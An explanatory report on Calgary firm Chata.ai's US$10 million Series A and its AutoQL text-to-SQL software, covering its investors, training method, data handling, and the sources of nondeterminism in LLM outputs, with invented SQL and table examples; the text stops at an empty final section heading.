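# Chata Technologies' $10 million Series A and its deterministic AI for finance

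## The funding round and the company behind it

Chata Technologies, which trades as Chata.ai, is a software company in Calgary, Canada. Its software lets people who do not program ask a company's database questions in plain English and get figures back. On January 21, 2026, it announced that it had raised US$10 million (C$13.8 million) in a Series A round, the usual name for a young company's first large sale of shares to professional investors. Chata wants to sell the software to more financial firms, and its main argument to them is that the software is "deterministic", meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same question if the data and model version have not changed. Generative systems such as ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question.

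Most of the new money came from two outside firms, 7RIDGE and Izou Partners. According to BetaKit's *Chata Technologies closes $10-million USD Series A to scale deterministic AI model*, neither had invested in Chata before, and existing shareholders, including founder and chief executive Kelly Cherniwchan, also took part. Izou's Jeremie Bacon joined the board. 7RIDGE, from London, manages private investments in financial services technology. Izou, from Chicago, has a broader focus that covers work, human connection and health. Chata raised the money entirely by selling shares, without taking on debt, according to Hemmadi (2026) in *Chata Technologies raises US$10M for AI analytics tools*, a briefing for the Canadian business news site The Logic.

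Accounts differ on whether 7RIDGE led the round alone or jointly with Izou. A lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms that the others accept. Chata called both firms "major investors" and named neither as the lead. Calgary.Tech's *Chata.ai Raises US$10M To Scale Precision AI for Finance* (2026) and Fintech.ca's *Calgary-Based Chata.ai Raises US$10M To Bring Precision AI to Financial Analytics* (2026) both name 7RIDGE as the lead and Izou as a participant, but the articles are very similar and the sites share a publisher, so they count as one source. Preqin's *Chata Technologies Inc*, a profile in a database of private investments, lists the two firms as joint leads, but it omits Izou from its current investors, which casts doubt on its accuracy. Izou's board seat fits joint leadership slightly better than a minor role, but does not prove it.

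Cherniwchan told Hemmadi that the money would go toward sales, marketing and hiring. He planned to expand Chata's staff of 42 by up to two-thirds, to about 70. Calgary.Tech also lists product development as a use of the money. Chata named three markets for the expansion: traditional finance, decentralized finance (DeFi) and "wealthtech". Traditional finance covers banks, brokers and fund managers. DeFi covers lending, trading and similar services that run without a bank as intermediary, as programs on a blockchain, which is a ledger shared by many computers. Wealthtech is software for people who manage other people's savings.

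The two firms gave similar reasons for investing. Veronica Augustsson, a partner at 7RIDGE, said that people in financial markets cannot get trusted data in real time without a technician's help. She said Chata's model, which runs on ordinary processors, offers the scale and audit trail (a record of how each figure was produced) that large institutions require. Bacon said that Chata had solved a problem of cost and trust that had held the industry back, and that traditional and decentralized finance need transparent tools as they converge.

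Chata's announcement gave no valuation, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the company the US$10 million bought. It also left out Chata's revenue, the amount each investor put in, and the names of any paying customers. Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov, in *Chata.ai*, a short note for the analyst firm Info-Tech Research Group, put Chata's prices at US$15,000 and up for a trial project or a small model, plus five US cents per "outcome", which they do not define. Preqin describes annual licenses instead. Neither account is enough to estimate revenue without knowing how many customers Chata has.

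Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov say the software is in use in financial services, banking, supply chains, railways, government and healthcare, but they name no customers. A Chata brochure hosted by Microsoft quotes a satisfied customer, identified only as a director at a leading sports-apparel retailer. Chata also has an entry in LVMH's start-up program, La Maison des Startups LVMH's *Chata*, but a place in the program doesn't show that the luxury group has bought the software. Cuspera's *AutoQL Overview*, a page on a software review site, includes a notice that Chata has reached "Awardable" status in the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, which serves the US military. The Department of War's *Tradewinds* page describes the marketplace as a collection of pitch videos that have already been through a competition, so that officials can move to a contract quickly. Awardable status therefore makes a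 contract possible but doesn't show that Chata has one.

Private companies commonly stay silent in this way, and banks in particular often forbid their suppliers to name them. As a result, outsiders cannot judge demand for the product from the round alone. Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov, who think well of the technology, call the company's funding modest by current AI standards. They wonder whether a team of 42 can establish itself in its chosen markets before richer competitors build something similar.

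### Databases, SQL and the job the software does

Most business records are stored in relational databases, which organize data into tables linked by shared columns. A wealth manager might keep one table of clients, another of accounts and a third of trades. Each trade record includes an account number and each account record includes a client number, so a program can trace any trade to the client.

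The standard language for asking questions of such a database is SQL, short for Structured Query Language. Private Capital Journal, in an early article on Chata, gave an example of what a user of its first product might type: "what were my sales over the past three months for Product A". An analyst who wanted the same figure straight from a database would write something like this:

```
SELECT SUM(amount)
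FROM sales
WHERE product = 'Product A'
  AND sale_date >= '2026-01-01'
  AND sale_date <  '2026-04-01';
```

The first line specifies which column to add up, the second which table to look in, and the rest which rows to include. The database follows these instructions mechanically, so running the query again on the same rows gives the same total. Turning the English question into SQL takes judgment. "Sales" might mean invoices sent or payments received, before or after refunds. "The past three months" might end today or on the last day of the previous month. An analyst who knows the business settles these points easily, but a manager who does not know SQL has to wait for that analyst to be free.

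Text-to-SQL is software that does the translation automatically. *Part I* (2026), a piece of research by the investment firm Activant Capital, describes a decades-old goal of letting anyone, from the chief executive to a junior analyst, type a question and immediately see an accurate answer. Many recent products use a large language model (LLM), such as GPT or Claude. An LLM is a general-purpose model, trained on vast amounts of text, that writes its output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. According to Activant Capital, these models easily produce grammatical SQL but often get the logic of the particular business wrong. The word "sales" in the example above presents this kind of difficulty.

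Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov report that Chata's text-to-SQL product, AutoQL, uses a small model built separately for each customer's database rather than a general-purpose LLM. A user types a question into a chat window, AutoQL writes the query, and the database returns the figures. The user can then set the question to run automatically. Hemmadi describes clients in financial services, crypto and wealth management who set up automatic alerts and reports on trades, customers or revenue. Chata markets these standing queries as "AI workers". Other programs can also call AutoQL, including LLM-based agents that handle the conversation and use AutoQL to retrieve the figures. Chata therefore presents its product as a companion to generative AI as well as an alternative.

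Cherniwchan's reason for starting with finance is liability. If a generative system writes the wrong query and a client acts on the result, he told Hemmadi, "that's a lawsuit". The concern is reasonable, since a wrong figure does more harm in a regulatory filing than in most other places. But consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, because a program can write the same wrong query every time.

### From bookkeeping to banks

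Chata first aimed its software at accountants and bookkeepers handling small-business accounts. They would connect it to a client's data in QuickBooks Online, a bookkeeping program, and type questions in a text box instead of exporting the data to a spreadsheet and doing the calculations there. In late 2017, Chata raised a first seed round of $2.5 million from private investors in the Calgary area. Private Capital Journal reported at the time that the company was about to show its software at QuickBooks Connect, a Silicon Valley conference for QuickBooks users.

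The product went on sale in early 2018 under the name Chata.ai. According to an earlier BetaKit article, it connected to the payment company Stripe and the accounting programs Xero and Sage, as well as QuickBooks. The team then concluded that the technology could serve more people than accountants and small-business owners, and changed its target customers. Its next product, Data Messenger, was a chat window that other software companies could place inside their own programs so users could ask questions about their data without leaving the page. Chata raised a second seed round of C$4.5 million to develop it. Two local firms, Bluesky Equities and Prairie Merchant Corporation, joined the round but did not lead it, and Chata did not disclose the other investors.

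AutoQL was Chata's flagship product by March 2021, when two of the company's managers spoke about the importance of good training data at an online meetup held by Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute. AutoQL is "API-first", meaning Chata built it mainly for other programs to call, with an optional chat window. It reached customers partly through larger companies' platforms. Chata announced that AutoQL was available on Microsoft Azure, the cloud service where many firms already keep their databases, and pitched it there to software vendors and to large enterprises with their own data. Akshay (2022) described a similar link with Vertica, a database product for large-scale analysis, in *Announcing our Integration with Chata*.

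Public money paid for some of the research. National Research Council Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, a federal register, lists a C$465,000 agreement that ran from January 2022 to March 2023 under the council's Industrial Research Assistance Program. The project, "Knowledge Aware Language Models", was meant to let non-technical staff query both structured data, such as tables, and unstructured data, such as documents. The council had supported an earlier Chata project on computer-written text, which was to combine traditional and newer methods to keep the output under control. It was still supporting the company in the period before the Series A, and amended a later agreement in October 2025. These records, which come from neither Chata nor its investors, show that the company was working on its own language models before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They contain no results and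 don't show how much of that research ended up in AutoQL.

The product's basic job has hardly changed, but Chata's name for the technology has. Around the time of its seed round, and on Azure, Chata called it "conversational AI". In *Chata.ai*, its profile in the local directory Built In Calgary, the company says it creates custom language models for its customers "using our generative AI technology". By January 2026 Chata was calling the technology "deterministic AI" and contrasting it with generative AI. The generative and deterministic descriptions may be compatible, since a company can use generative methods to build a model that then behaves deterministically. Still, a buyer should treat each label as marketing until Chata explains the technology behind it.

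Published sources differ on when the company started. Private Capital Journal gives 2011, while Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov, Preqin and Built In Calgary give 2016. BetaKit wrote that Chata "launched in 2017", and both the LVMH entry and Open Ecosystem's *Chata.ai*, another directory profile, give the same year. Cherniwchan may have set up the company in 2016 and begun operating publicly in 2017, which would explain the two later dates. The 2011 date is harder to explain. It comes from the oldest of these accounts, so it may refer to an earlier business of the founder's, or it may be a mistake.

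Chata's total funding is less clear, and Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov give two different figures in the same note. Their table of company facts lists "$27 million including pre-seed", but they later cite US$13 million plus the US$10 million Series A, which makes US$23 million. A mix-up of currencies would explain the difference. The Series A was worth C$13.8 million, so if the earlier US$13 million was really C$13 million, the total is C$26.8 million, almost exactly the table's figure. In that case, Chata has raised a little under US$20 million in total.

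A weaker source supports this. Aging Analytics' *Chata company*, a directory entry from before the Series A, puts total funding at $10.2 million and lists the latest financing as a convertible note, a loan that later turns into shares. If the total is in US dollars, it equals between C$13 million and C$14 million at the exchange rates of recent years. The entry also lists Chata under medicine, so it deserves little weight alone. But a convertible note would help explain the C$13 million, since the two seed rounds that the press covered add up to only about C$7 million. The rest presumably came from the note and the "pre-seed" money that the analysts mention.

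### The Canton connection

Chata is moving into decentralized finance, where its only visible presence is on the Canton Network, a blockchain for financial institutions. In Deutsche Börse's *Digital Asset Raises $135 Million to Accelerate Adoption of Canton Network* (2025), Digital Asset, the company that created Canton, describes the network as public and open for anyone to join, but says users can choose how private their transactions are. On most public blockchains, every participant can see every transaction, which a bank trading for its clients could hardly accept. Digital Asset lists bonds, money market funds, mortgages and repurchase agreements (short-term loans against securities) among the assets that institutions have put on Canton.

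The Canton Network's website lists Chata as a validator, a participant that runs the software for checking transactions on a blockchain. Chata also offers its analytics to other validators and to application developers on the network, so that their non-technical staff can query their own data. Chata wrote in its January announcement that its platform already worked with Canton data. This is stronger evidence that Chata is active in decentralized finance than a statement of plans would be, but the number of Canton members that use or pay for the analytics is not public.

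7RIDGE, one of Chata's new investors, has a much older interest in the same network. It invested in Digital Asset in April 2021, as part of a US$120 million round on which the law firm Proskauer (2021) advised it. It invested again in the US$135 million round of June 2025, seven months before the Chata deal. In June 2026 it joined a third round, of US$355 million, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that acted for the lead investor, a16z crypto. BNP Paribas, HSBC, Citadel Securities and S&P Global also took part.

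7RIDGE has backed both the company that created Canton and a company that sells analytics to Canton's members. Chata named Canton and 7RIDGE in the same announcement without mentioning the link. Investing in both is not improper, since investors often back companies that can do business with one another. But a good analytics tool would make Canton more useful to the banks that Digital Asset wants to attract, which gives 7RIDGE a reason to invest beyond AutoQL's merits as software. Augustsson did not include this among the reasons she gave in public.

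## How Chata's software turns a question into a database query

Chata does most of the work on AutoQL before any user types a question, by building a model for the customer's database. This takes weeks and involves Chata's staff as well as its software. The finished model then translates each question in seconds. The two most detailed public accounts are the note by Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov, who credit their diagrams to Chata, and Chata's own documentation for developers. The database company Vertica, which connected AutoQL to its own product in 2022, published a third account. Vertica is a business partner and therefore not neutral, but its staff installed and used the software.

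### Building a model for one database

Chata starts with the database's schema, which describes its tables, columns, data types and links but doesn't include the data itself. Customers can supply the schema in three ways, which Chata ranks in *Initial Database Connection*. Chata prefers to connect to a development copy of the database, where the customer already knows the right answers and can check the model against them. The customer can instead send a backup, which Chata restores in its own cloud, or spreadsheet-style files. Chata considers the files good enough for a trial but not for the best models.

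The schema then goes into what Chata calls its corpus generation engine. The engine's other input is the "Chata Logic Layer", which Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov describe as Chata's store of business language and logic. The engine combines the two to produce a corpus, or collection of training examples, containing a large number of plain-language questions, each paired with the database query that answers it.

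A small example shows what such pairs might look like. The tables, questions and SQL below are invented for illustration and are not Chata's output. A wealth manager keeps one table of clients and one of trades:

| client_id | name | region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adler Trust | East |
| 2 | Birch Holdings | West |
| 3 | Cole Family | East |

| trade_id | client_id | trade_date | fee |
|---|---|---|---|
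| 101 | 2 | 2026-02-27 | 95 |
| 102 | 1 | 2026-03-04 | 120 |
| 103 | 2 | 2026-03-11 | 80 |
| 104 | 3 | 2026-03-19 | 45 |
| 105 | 1 | 2026-03-31 | 60 |
| 106 | 2 | 2026-04-02 | 200 |

From the column names and the link between the tables, a generator could produce these four pairs:

```
total fees
   SELECT SUM(fee) FROM trades;

number of clients by region
   SELECT region, COUNT(*) FROM clients GROUP BY region;

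trades last month
   SELECT * FROM trades
   WHERE trade_date >= :month_start
     AND trade_date <  :next_month_start;

average fee by client
   SELECT c.name, AVG(t.fee)
   FROM trades t
   JOIN clients c ON c.client_id = t.client_id
   GROUP BY c.name;
```

The words that begin with a colon are placeholders that the software replaces with dates when someone asks the question. The fourth query needs a join, which matches rows in one table with rows in another, because fees and client names are in separate tables.

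The schema alone can't supply all the wording, because a manager may say "commission" or "revenue" when she means the fee column, and these tables don't link those words to it. The Logic Layer presumably supplies general synonyms like these, and Chata's staff add those specific to the customer. In *Training Data Generation*, Chata also mentions "advanced text scraping", or collecting existing text automatically, as a way to pick up a profession's jargon.

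Chata then trains a model on the pairs. According to Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov, the model learns to break a complex question into smaller parts and reassemble them into a query. They stress that it is not adapted from a general-purpose model. It would not work on another customer's schema, because it has learned to write queries about tables that customer doesn't have.

People remain involved throughout the process, and Chata describes its generation of training data as "semi-automated". Its *Integrator Services* sets out a schedule for new customers. Chata and the customer agree on one high-priority area of the database, and Chata produces a basic model for it in under two weeks. Users then try the model in a pilot of about three months, and Chata retrains it on their feedback. During the pilot, Chata asks for access to someone who knows the database and for about half an hour of the customer's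 time each week. Chata extends the model to the whole database only if the pilot succeeds. This process is a much larger commitment than opening a chatbot account, and the quality of the result depends partly on how well the customer's expert explains the business.

### Generative AI in the training data

Chata probably uses generative AI to write some of the training pairs, although the evidence is indirect. Llamall's *Chata.ai*, an unsigned directory profile, is the most specific source and states that the company creates training data with its own generative technology during the learning phase. Punjani's *Chata.AI Case Study*, an older synopsis for Info-Tech, also credits Chata with "proprietary generative AI technology", but it is weak evidence because Punjani produced it with ChatGPT. Chata's own statement on Built In Calgary, quoted earlier, doesn't specify the training data, and the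 developer documentation mentions only semi-automated techniques and text scraping.

The National Research Council's earlier support for controlled computer-written text fits this reading, since a company that needed thousands of varied but correct training questions would want such text.

Using generative AI at this stage could make AutoQL's answers wrong, but it would not make them inconsistent, because the generator finishes running before the first user asks a question. If the generator paired the question "net fees by region" with a query that adds up fees before refunds, the model would learn that mistake. Chata tests each model before release, and the pilot should catch the more obvious errors, but Chata hasn't explained how it checks the pairs or what share of them a person reads.

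### Answering a question

Suppose that on April 15, 2026, a manager at the invented firm types "total fees by region last month". Her question is not among the four training pairs, but every part of it is. Chata's *Data Messenger User Guide*, written for users of the chat window, advises people to signal these parts with particular words: "total" or "average" for a calculation, "by" for a grouping, and phrases such as "over the last 6 months" for a period. A model that had learned the parts separately could combine them like this:

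| Part of the question | Meaning | Part of the query |
|---|---|---|
| total fees | add up the fee column | SUM(t.fee) |
| by region | one total for each region | GROUP BY c.region |
| last month | March 1 to March 31 | WHERE t.trade_date ... |
| (unstated) | match trades to clients | JOIN clients c ... |

The manager never mentions the last part. The model has to infer from the schema that fees and regions are in different tables and that the client number connects them. The full query would be:

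```
SELECT c.region, SUM(t.fee) AS total_fees
FROM trades t
JOIN clients c ON c.client_id = t.client_id
WHERE t.trade_date >= '2026-03-01'
  AND t.trade_date <  '2026-04-01'
GROUP BY c.region;
```

The database leaves out the trades of February 27 and April 2, adds up the other four and returns two rows:

| region | total_fees |
|---|---|
| East | 225 |
| West | 80 |

The database did all the arithmetic here, which is the main attraction of text-to-SQL. A chatbot that writes "225" directly may have made the number up, whereas this 225 is the sum of three recorded fees. The risk is that the model writes the wrong query. If it had left out the two date conditions, the database would have returned 375 for the West instead of 80, and both numbers look equally believable.

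Chata trains the main model on the database schema, which includes the clients table's name column but not the names in it, such as Birch Holdings. If the manager adds "for Birch" to her question, the software has to match "Birch" to the right entry. Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov describe a small helper model that does this for account names, fund codes and similar labels, and runs only when someone asks a question. In *User Experience Enhancing Models*, Chata lists several other supporting models. One completes questions as the user types, another provides a searchable catalog of possible questions, and a third detects ambiguous wording and offers clearer versions.

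If these steps don't settle the meaning, AutoQL returns no data. Chata writes in its *FAQs* that this happens when the system is "not confident" in its SQL, when the question remains unclear, or when the database doesn't hold what the user wants. It expects 87–95% of queries to succeed. A refusal is more useful than a wrong figure, provided the system can detect when it is likely to be wrong. The word "confident" suggests that AutoQL calculates some kind of score for its own output. Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov contrast AutoQL with "probabilistic" systems, but a model that ranks possible queries by likelihood and always picks the top one would fit both descriptions.

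Chata explains in *How AutoQL Works* that AutoQL sends the finished query to the database through a read-only connection. A badly written query can therefore return the wrong rows but cannot change or delete any. Older systems often have no suitable connection. According to Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov, customers with these systems export data on a schedule, perhaps hourly or daily, to a copy of AutoQL in their own cloud. The answers are only as current as the latest export.

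The user sees a table or chart with a line headed "Interpreted As", which shows how AutoQL interpreted the question. A manager who can't read SQL might notice from this line, for example, that the software took "last month" to mean the past 30 days. The customer's administrators can also see the original question, the user's ID, the SQL and whether the query succeeded. According to Vertica, ordinary users see the SQL only if an administrator allows it. Vertica turned that option on and also found AutoQL's queries in its database's own logs. Those logs are valuable because they record what the database ran, independently of Chata's software.

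The answer to a question also depends on the user's filters and permissions. The chat window lets a user "lock" a filter, such as the East region, which AutoQL then applies to every later question, either for that session or until the user removes it. AutoQL also sends the user's identity with each question, so that people see only the rows they have permission to see. In the example, a manager with no filter would get 225 and 80, while a colleague who had locked the East region weeks ago would get only 225. Both answers are correct, but to understand why they differ, the two would have to read the "Interpreted As" line, which shows the locked filter.

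### The closest published research

Chata has not published a scientific paper on AutoQL, but other researchers have tested its underlying idea of training a model on questions and queries that a program has generated from a schema. An early example is DBPal, which Utama, Weir and colleagues (2018) presented in *An End-to-end Neural Natural Language Interface for Databases*. At the time, most text-to-SQL models learned from hand-written examples, and a new database needed new ones.

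DBPal's designers instead wrote a set of templates once, each pairing a question with a query that had matching blanks. Software filled the blanks with table and column names from any database it was given. It then replaced phrases in the questions with synonyms and deleted words at random, so that the model would also learn from clipped or unusual wording. When a user asked a question, DBPal replaced names and numbers with placeholders before translating it and put them back afterward. Chata similarly uses a schema-based corpus and a helper model for names, though there is no evidence that it borrowed from DBPal.

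Utama, Weir and colleagues tested DBPal on 399 questions about a simple database of hospital patients, without giving it any hand-written examples for that database. It translated about 76% of them correctly, including nearly all of the plainly worded questions but little more than a third of those that left part of their meaning unstated. The result supports Chata's basic approach, since a generated corpus was enough to train a working model. It also shows the weakness of templates, since it's hard for the people writing them to anticipate what users will leave out.

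LLMs have since made it possible to generate far more varied examples. *OmniSQL* (Li et al., 2025) used them to create more than 16,000 synthetic databases and 2.5 million training examples. The system wrote each SQL query first and then a question to match it. This order lets a program run each query and discard any that fail. Checking that the question means the same thing as the query is harder, so errors are more likely to be in the question's wording.

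Li and colleagues used the examples to train models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. On nine test sets, these models matched or beat leading general-purpose models of the time, including GPT-4o. This is good evidence that generated data can make a specialized model competitive with a much larger general one, but it is weaker evidence for AutoQL. Li and colleagues started with models that had already learned a great deal about language and code, and trained them to handle databases they had never seen. Chata builds a smaller model that only has to handle one database, which is easier, but that model has much less general knowledge of language to draw on when a user phrases a question oddly.

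### Why new combinations are difficult

AutoQL's value depends on how well it answers questions that were not in its training data. Even a modest database, with 20 columns to measure, 4 calculations, 15 ways to group the results and 10 time periods, allows 12,000 different questions. Adding a second grouping, as in Chata's example "Total sales by customer by month this year", raises the number above 80,000, and filters raise it further. Each question also has many possible wordings.

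Some older systems avoided the problem with intent classification, which matches each question to the nearest item on a fixed list of prepared requests. Chata emphasizes that AutoQL instead writes a new query for each question. This lets it answer questions nobody prepared for, but only if the model can combine familiar parts in new ways.

People do this easily. Anyone who understands "clients by region" and "total fees" also understands "total fees by region". A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern language models, is not guaranteed to do the same. Training adjusts its parameters until it gives the right output for the training examples, but doesn't force it to store "by region" as a separate, reusable part. In the four invented pairs above, "by region" appears only with a count of clients, so a network could get all four right by learning that "by region" means counting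 clients. It would then fail on the manager's question.

Lake and Baroni (2018) demonstrated the problem in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They trained networks to turn simple commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In training, the networks saw "jump" only on its own, along with many longer commands that used other verbs. On test commands such as "jump twice", even the best network got only about 1% right.

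In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (2018), Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues found a related weakness in text-to-SQL systems. The usual tests often contained new questions whose queries had already appeared in training, so a system could score well by recognizing the query and filling in the details. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers tested the systems on queries with structures absent from training.

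Scientific American's *New Training Method Helps AI Generalize like People Do* reports on a later study in Nature, which found that a training procedure designed to teach recombination made a network much better at it. Chata's "compositional learning" may use a similar idea. Chata also controls its training data, so for a single schema it can generate so many combinations that few real questions are entirely new. Lake and Baroni deliberately withheld this advantage from their networks. An outsider would then find it hard to tell whether Chata's system was memorizing or recombining, and for common questions the difference wouldn't matter to the customer.

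Chata has disclosed too little to show how AutoQL handles rare questions. Vertica describes an AutoQL language model as "a few" deep-learning models, meaning neural networks with many layers, but Chata has not published their design or size. It also hasn't explained whether a network breaks up the question and assembles the SQL, or whether hand-written rules do part of that work. Rules would combine known parts reliably but handle unexpected wording badly, while a network would be more flexible but less predictable. Chata has not released scores on any public text-to-SQL test, and Vertica's account gives examples of successful questions but doesn't measure accuracy.

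A customer can fill part of this gap during the pilot by writing a few dozen questions that combine three or four conditions, keeping them from Chata until the model is finished, and comparing the model's answers with those of the customer's own analysts. Questions that users have submitted as feedback would be a poor test because Chata retrains the model on them.

### Where the customer's data goes

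Sources contradict each other about where AutoQL runs and what Chata stores. Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov write that "nothing leaves the customer's environment at any stage", but Chata states in its *FAQs* that it keeps names from the customer's database in its own cloud. For example, it stores the fact that "Jane Doe" exists so that AutoQL can write the right query when a user asks what she bought last month. Chata also stores users' questions, and it says it does not yet let customers host AutoQL themselves. The contradiction matters for banks because a list of client names is itself confidential.

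The *FAQs*' answer about hosting is almost certainly out of date. In July 2022, Akshay announced a Vertica article with instructions for installing AutoQL on a customer's own computers or cloud account. Chata last edited the *FAQs* around August 2025 but seems to have left the old answer in place. Two listings that look more recent also describe self-hosting. TELUS's *AutoQL by Chata.ai*, an entry in the Canadian telecom company's software marketplace, describes a version that the customer installs and operates in its own cloud. Numeum's *Chata.ai*, an entry in a French industry directory that reads like Chata's own copy, says the software runs entirely in the customer's environment.

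The answer about names may still be accurate for some customers. Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov list several ways to install AutoQL, from a shared cloud service to a private system with no outside connection. Chata says in *Architecture*, an older page about the shared service, that it refreshes its stored names on a schedule the customer's software provider can set. Customers that use the shared service should therefore assume that Chata holds their names and questions, while those that host AutoQL themselves can keep the helper model and the names it needs on their own machines.

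Even then, "at any stage" is too strong if Chata still builds models as it did in 2022. Vertica reported that Chata's team created and tested each model in Chata's cloud, connected to a staging database or a backup of the real one, before sending the model to the customer. Chata trains the main model on the schema alone, but a full backup also contains the data, and Chata has that backup while it builds the model. Customers can avoid this by supplying a development database filled with invented records. According to the TELUS listing, which gives no details, customers can also design and manage models on their own systems.

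Updates may also require an outside connection. In the installation Vertica described, the customer's system downloaded the software, the finished models and later changes from Chata. AutoQL also has a button for reporting wrong answers. Chata uses these reports to improve the model, so they have to reach whoever retrains it. A system with no outside connection would need another way to exchange updates and reports, and Chata has not publicly described one.

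## What makes an AI system deterministic

Chata's main claim for AutoQL is that the same question always gets the same answer. Several things besides the user's words affect an answer, so the claim needs an exact definition before anyone can test it. A system is deterministic if its answer is a function of four inputs:

```
answer = f(question, model version, data, clock)
```

A mathematical function gives exactly one output for each combination of inputs. If all four inputs are the same on two occasions, the answers must be identical. If any input has changed, the answers may differ without breaking the definition. The question includes the filters and permissions that AutoQL sends with the user's words.

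### Three test cases

At the invented wealth management firm with six trades, a manager asks for "total fees" at 10:00 and gets 600. At 10:05 the firm records a seventh trade with a fee of 50, and at 10:10 she asks again and gets 650. The system is still deterministic because it ran the same SQL query both times and only the data changed. Returning 600 again would have been wrong.

New data can also change the query itself. If the firm takes on a client called Birch Capital, "Birch" could mean either that client or Birch Holdings, and a question that worked yesterday may now need clarifying. A test for determinism therefore has to rerun the system on a frozen copy of the data, because a rerun on live data tests the system and the data together. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) makes this distinction between frozen and live data for AI systems that carry out financial tasks.

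The second case involves the clock. On March 20 the manager asks for "total fees last month" and gets 95, the fee on the only February trade. On April 15 she types the same words and gets 305, the total for March. The dates in the query should change in this way. If the definition left out the clock, a system that handled "last month" correctly would not count as deterministic, but one that always returned February's fees would. The clock includes the time zone, because for more than half a day around the end of each month, users in Tokyo and Calgary who ask about "last month" may mean different months.

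In the third case, Chata retrains the model overnight. On Monday, the model answers "revenue by client" by adding up the fee column. Several users report that revenue should exclude refunds, and on Tuesday the new model subtracts them. Both models may be deterministic, but the manager's figure has changed even though the trades and dates have not. This case matters most in practice because users can check the date and the data but may not know that the model is new. BetaKit wrote that Chata's platform can give "100 percent consistent responses". If retraining ever changes an answer, that can be true only between one retraining and the next. A customer that needs to reproduce last quarter's figure should ask whether Chata keeps old models and keep a copy of the old data.

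### Sampling and temperature

Chatbots built on LLMs usually fail this definition, partly because their developers want them to. At each step, an LLM computes a score for every token it could write next. Software converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax and then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. For a token with score z(i), the formula is:

```
p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / [exp(z(1)/T) + exp(z(2)/T) + ... + exp(z(n)/T)]
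```

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Taking the exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the software favors the highest score.

Suppose a model has written "SELECT" and is considering three tokens, with scores of 2 for SUM, 1 for AVG and 0 for COUNT. The probabilities depend on the temperature:

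| Temperature | SUM | AVG | COUNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| close to 0 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% |

At a temperature of 1, two runs would pick the same token only about half the time. Two runs of a real model usually agree on the next token much more often than this, but small chances of a difference add up over a long answer. If two runs had a 99.9% chance of agreeing on each token, they would produce the same 40-token query about 96% of the time and the same 500-token essay about 61% of the time.

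At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the token with the highest score. This method, called greedy decoding, removes the random choice.

Even random sampling can be repeatable. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running LLMs, adds seeded noise to the scores so that the same input and seed always give the same token. The seed then becomes a fifth input in the definition.

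### Rounding and server load

Greedy decoding ought to make an LLM repeat itself exactly, but often it doesn't. The cause is the way computers round numbers. Most software stores decimals in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions:

```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20  =  0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)  =  0.1
```

Ordinary floating-point numbers hold about 16 digits, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 (a 1 followed by 20 zeros) leaves it unchanged, and subtracting 1e20 then gives zero. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1. The example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The post also describes adding eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders, which gave 102 different totals.

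An LLM performs enormous numbers of additions for each token. When researchers at Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), they got exactly the same result every time. The lab showed that many engineers were mostly wrong in assuming that the order of these additions varied because GPUs do thousands of calculations at once and add up the results as they finish.

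The order in which numbers are added changes because of other users. To save time, a server processes several people's requests together in a batch. In a large batch, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a sum into pieces, give them to different cores and combine the subtotals. The same four numbers might be added as ((a + b) + c) + d when the service is busy and as (a + b) + (c + d) when it is quiet. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, which the user cannot see or control.

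The resulting differences are tiny and usually have no effect on the text. But when two tokens are almost tied for most likely, a change in the last digit can reverse their order. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of processor and found negligible variation when a probability was close to 0 or 1, but significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. After one token changes, the model continues from different text. When Gond and colleagues reran requests on a busier server, the new answers typically matched the old ones for hundreds of tokens, but most had almost nothing in common after the first difference.

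Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and eight giving "New York City".

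The researchers then replaced the routines that add up numbers with "batch-invariant" versions, which add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical, but the fix made the software slower. In a test on a smaller model with 1,000 short requests, the standard software took 26 seconds, their first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved version took 42 seconds.

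"Model version" in the definition therefore has to cover the serving software and its settings as well as the model's parameters. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an LLM system as deterministic if, for a fixed model and configuration, the same prompt and the same starting state of the random number generator always produce the same scores, down to the last bit. A later experiment on medical documents showed that the configuration has to include the hardware too.

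### What software and providers offer in 2026

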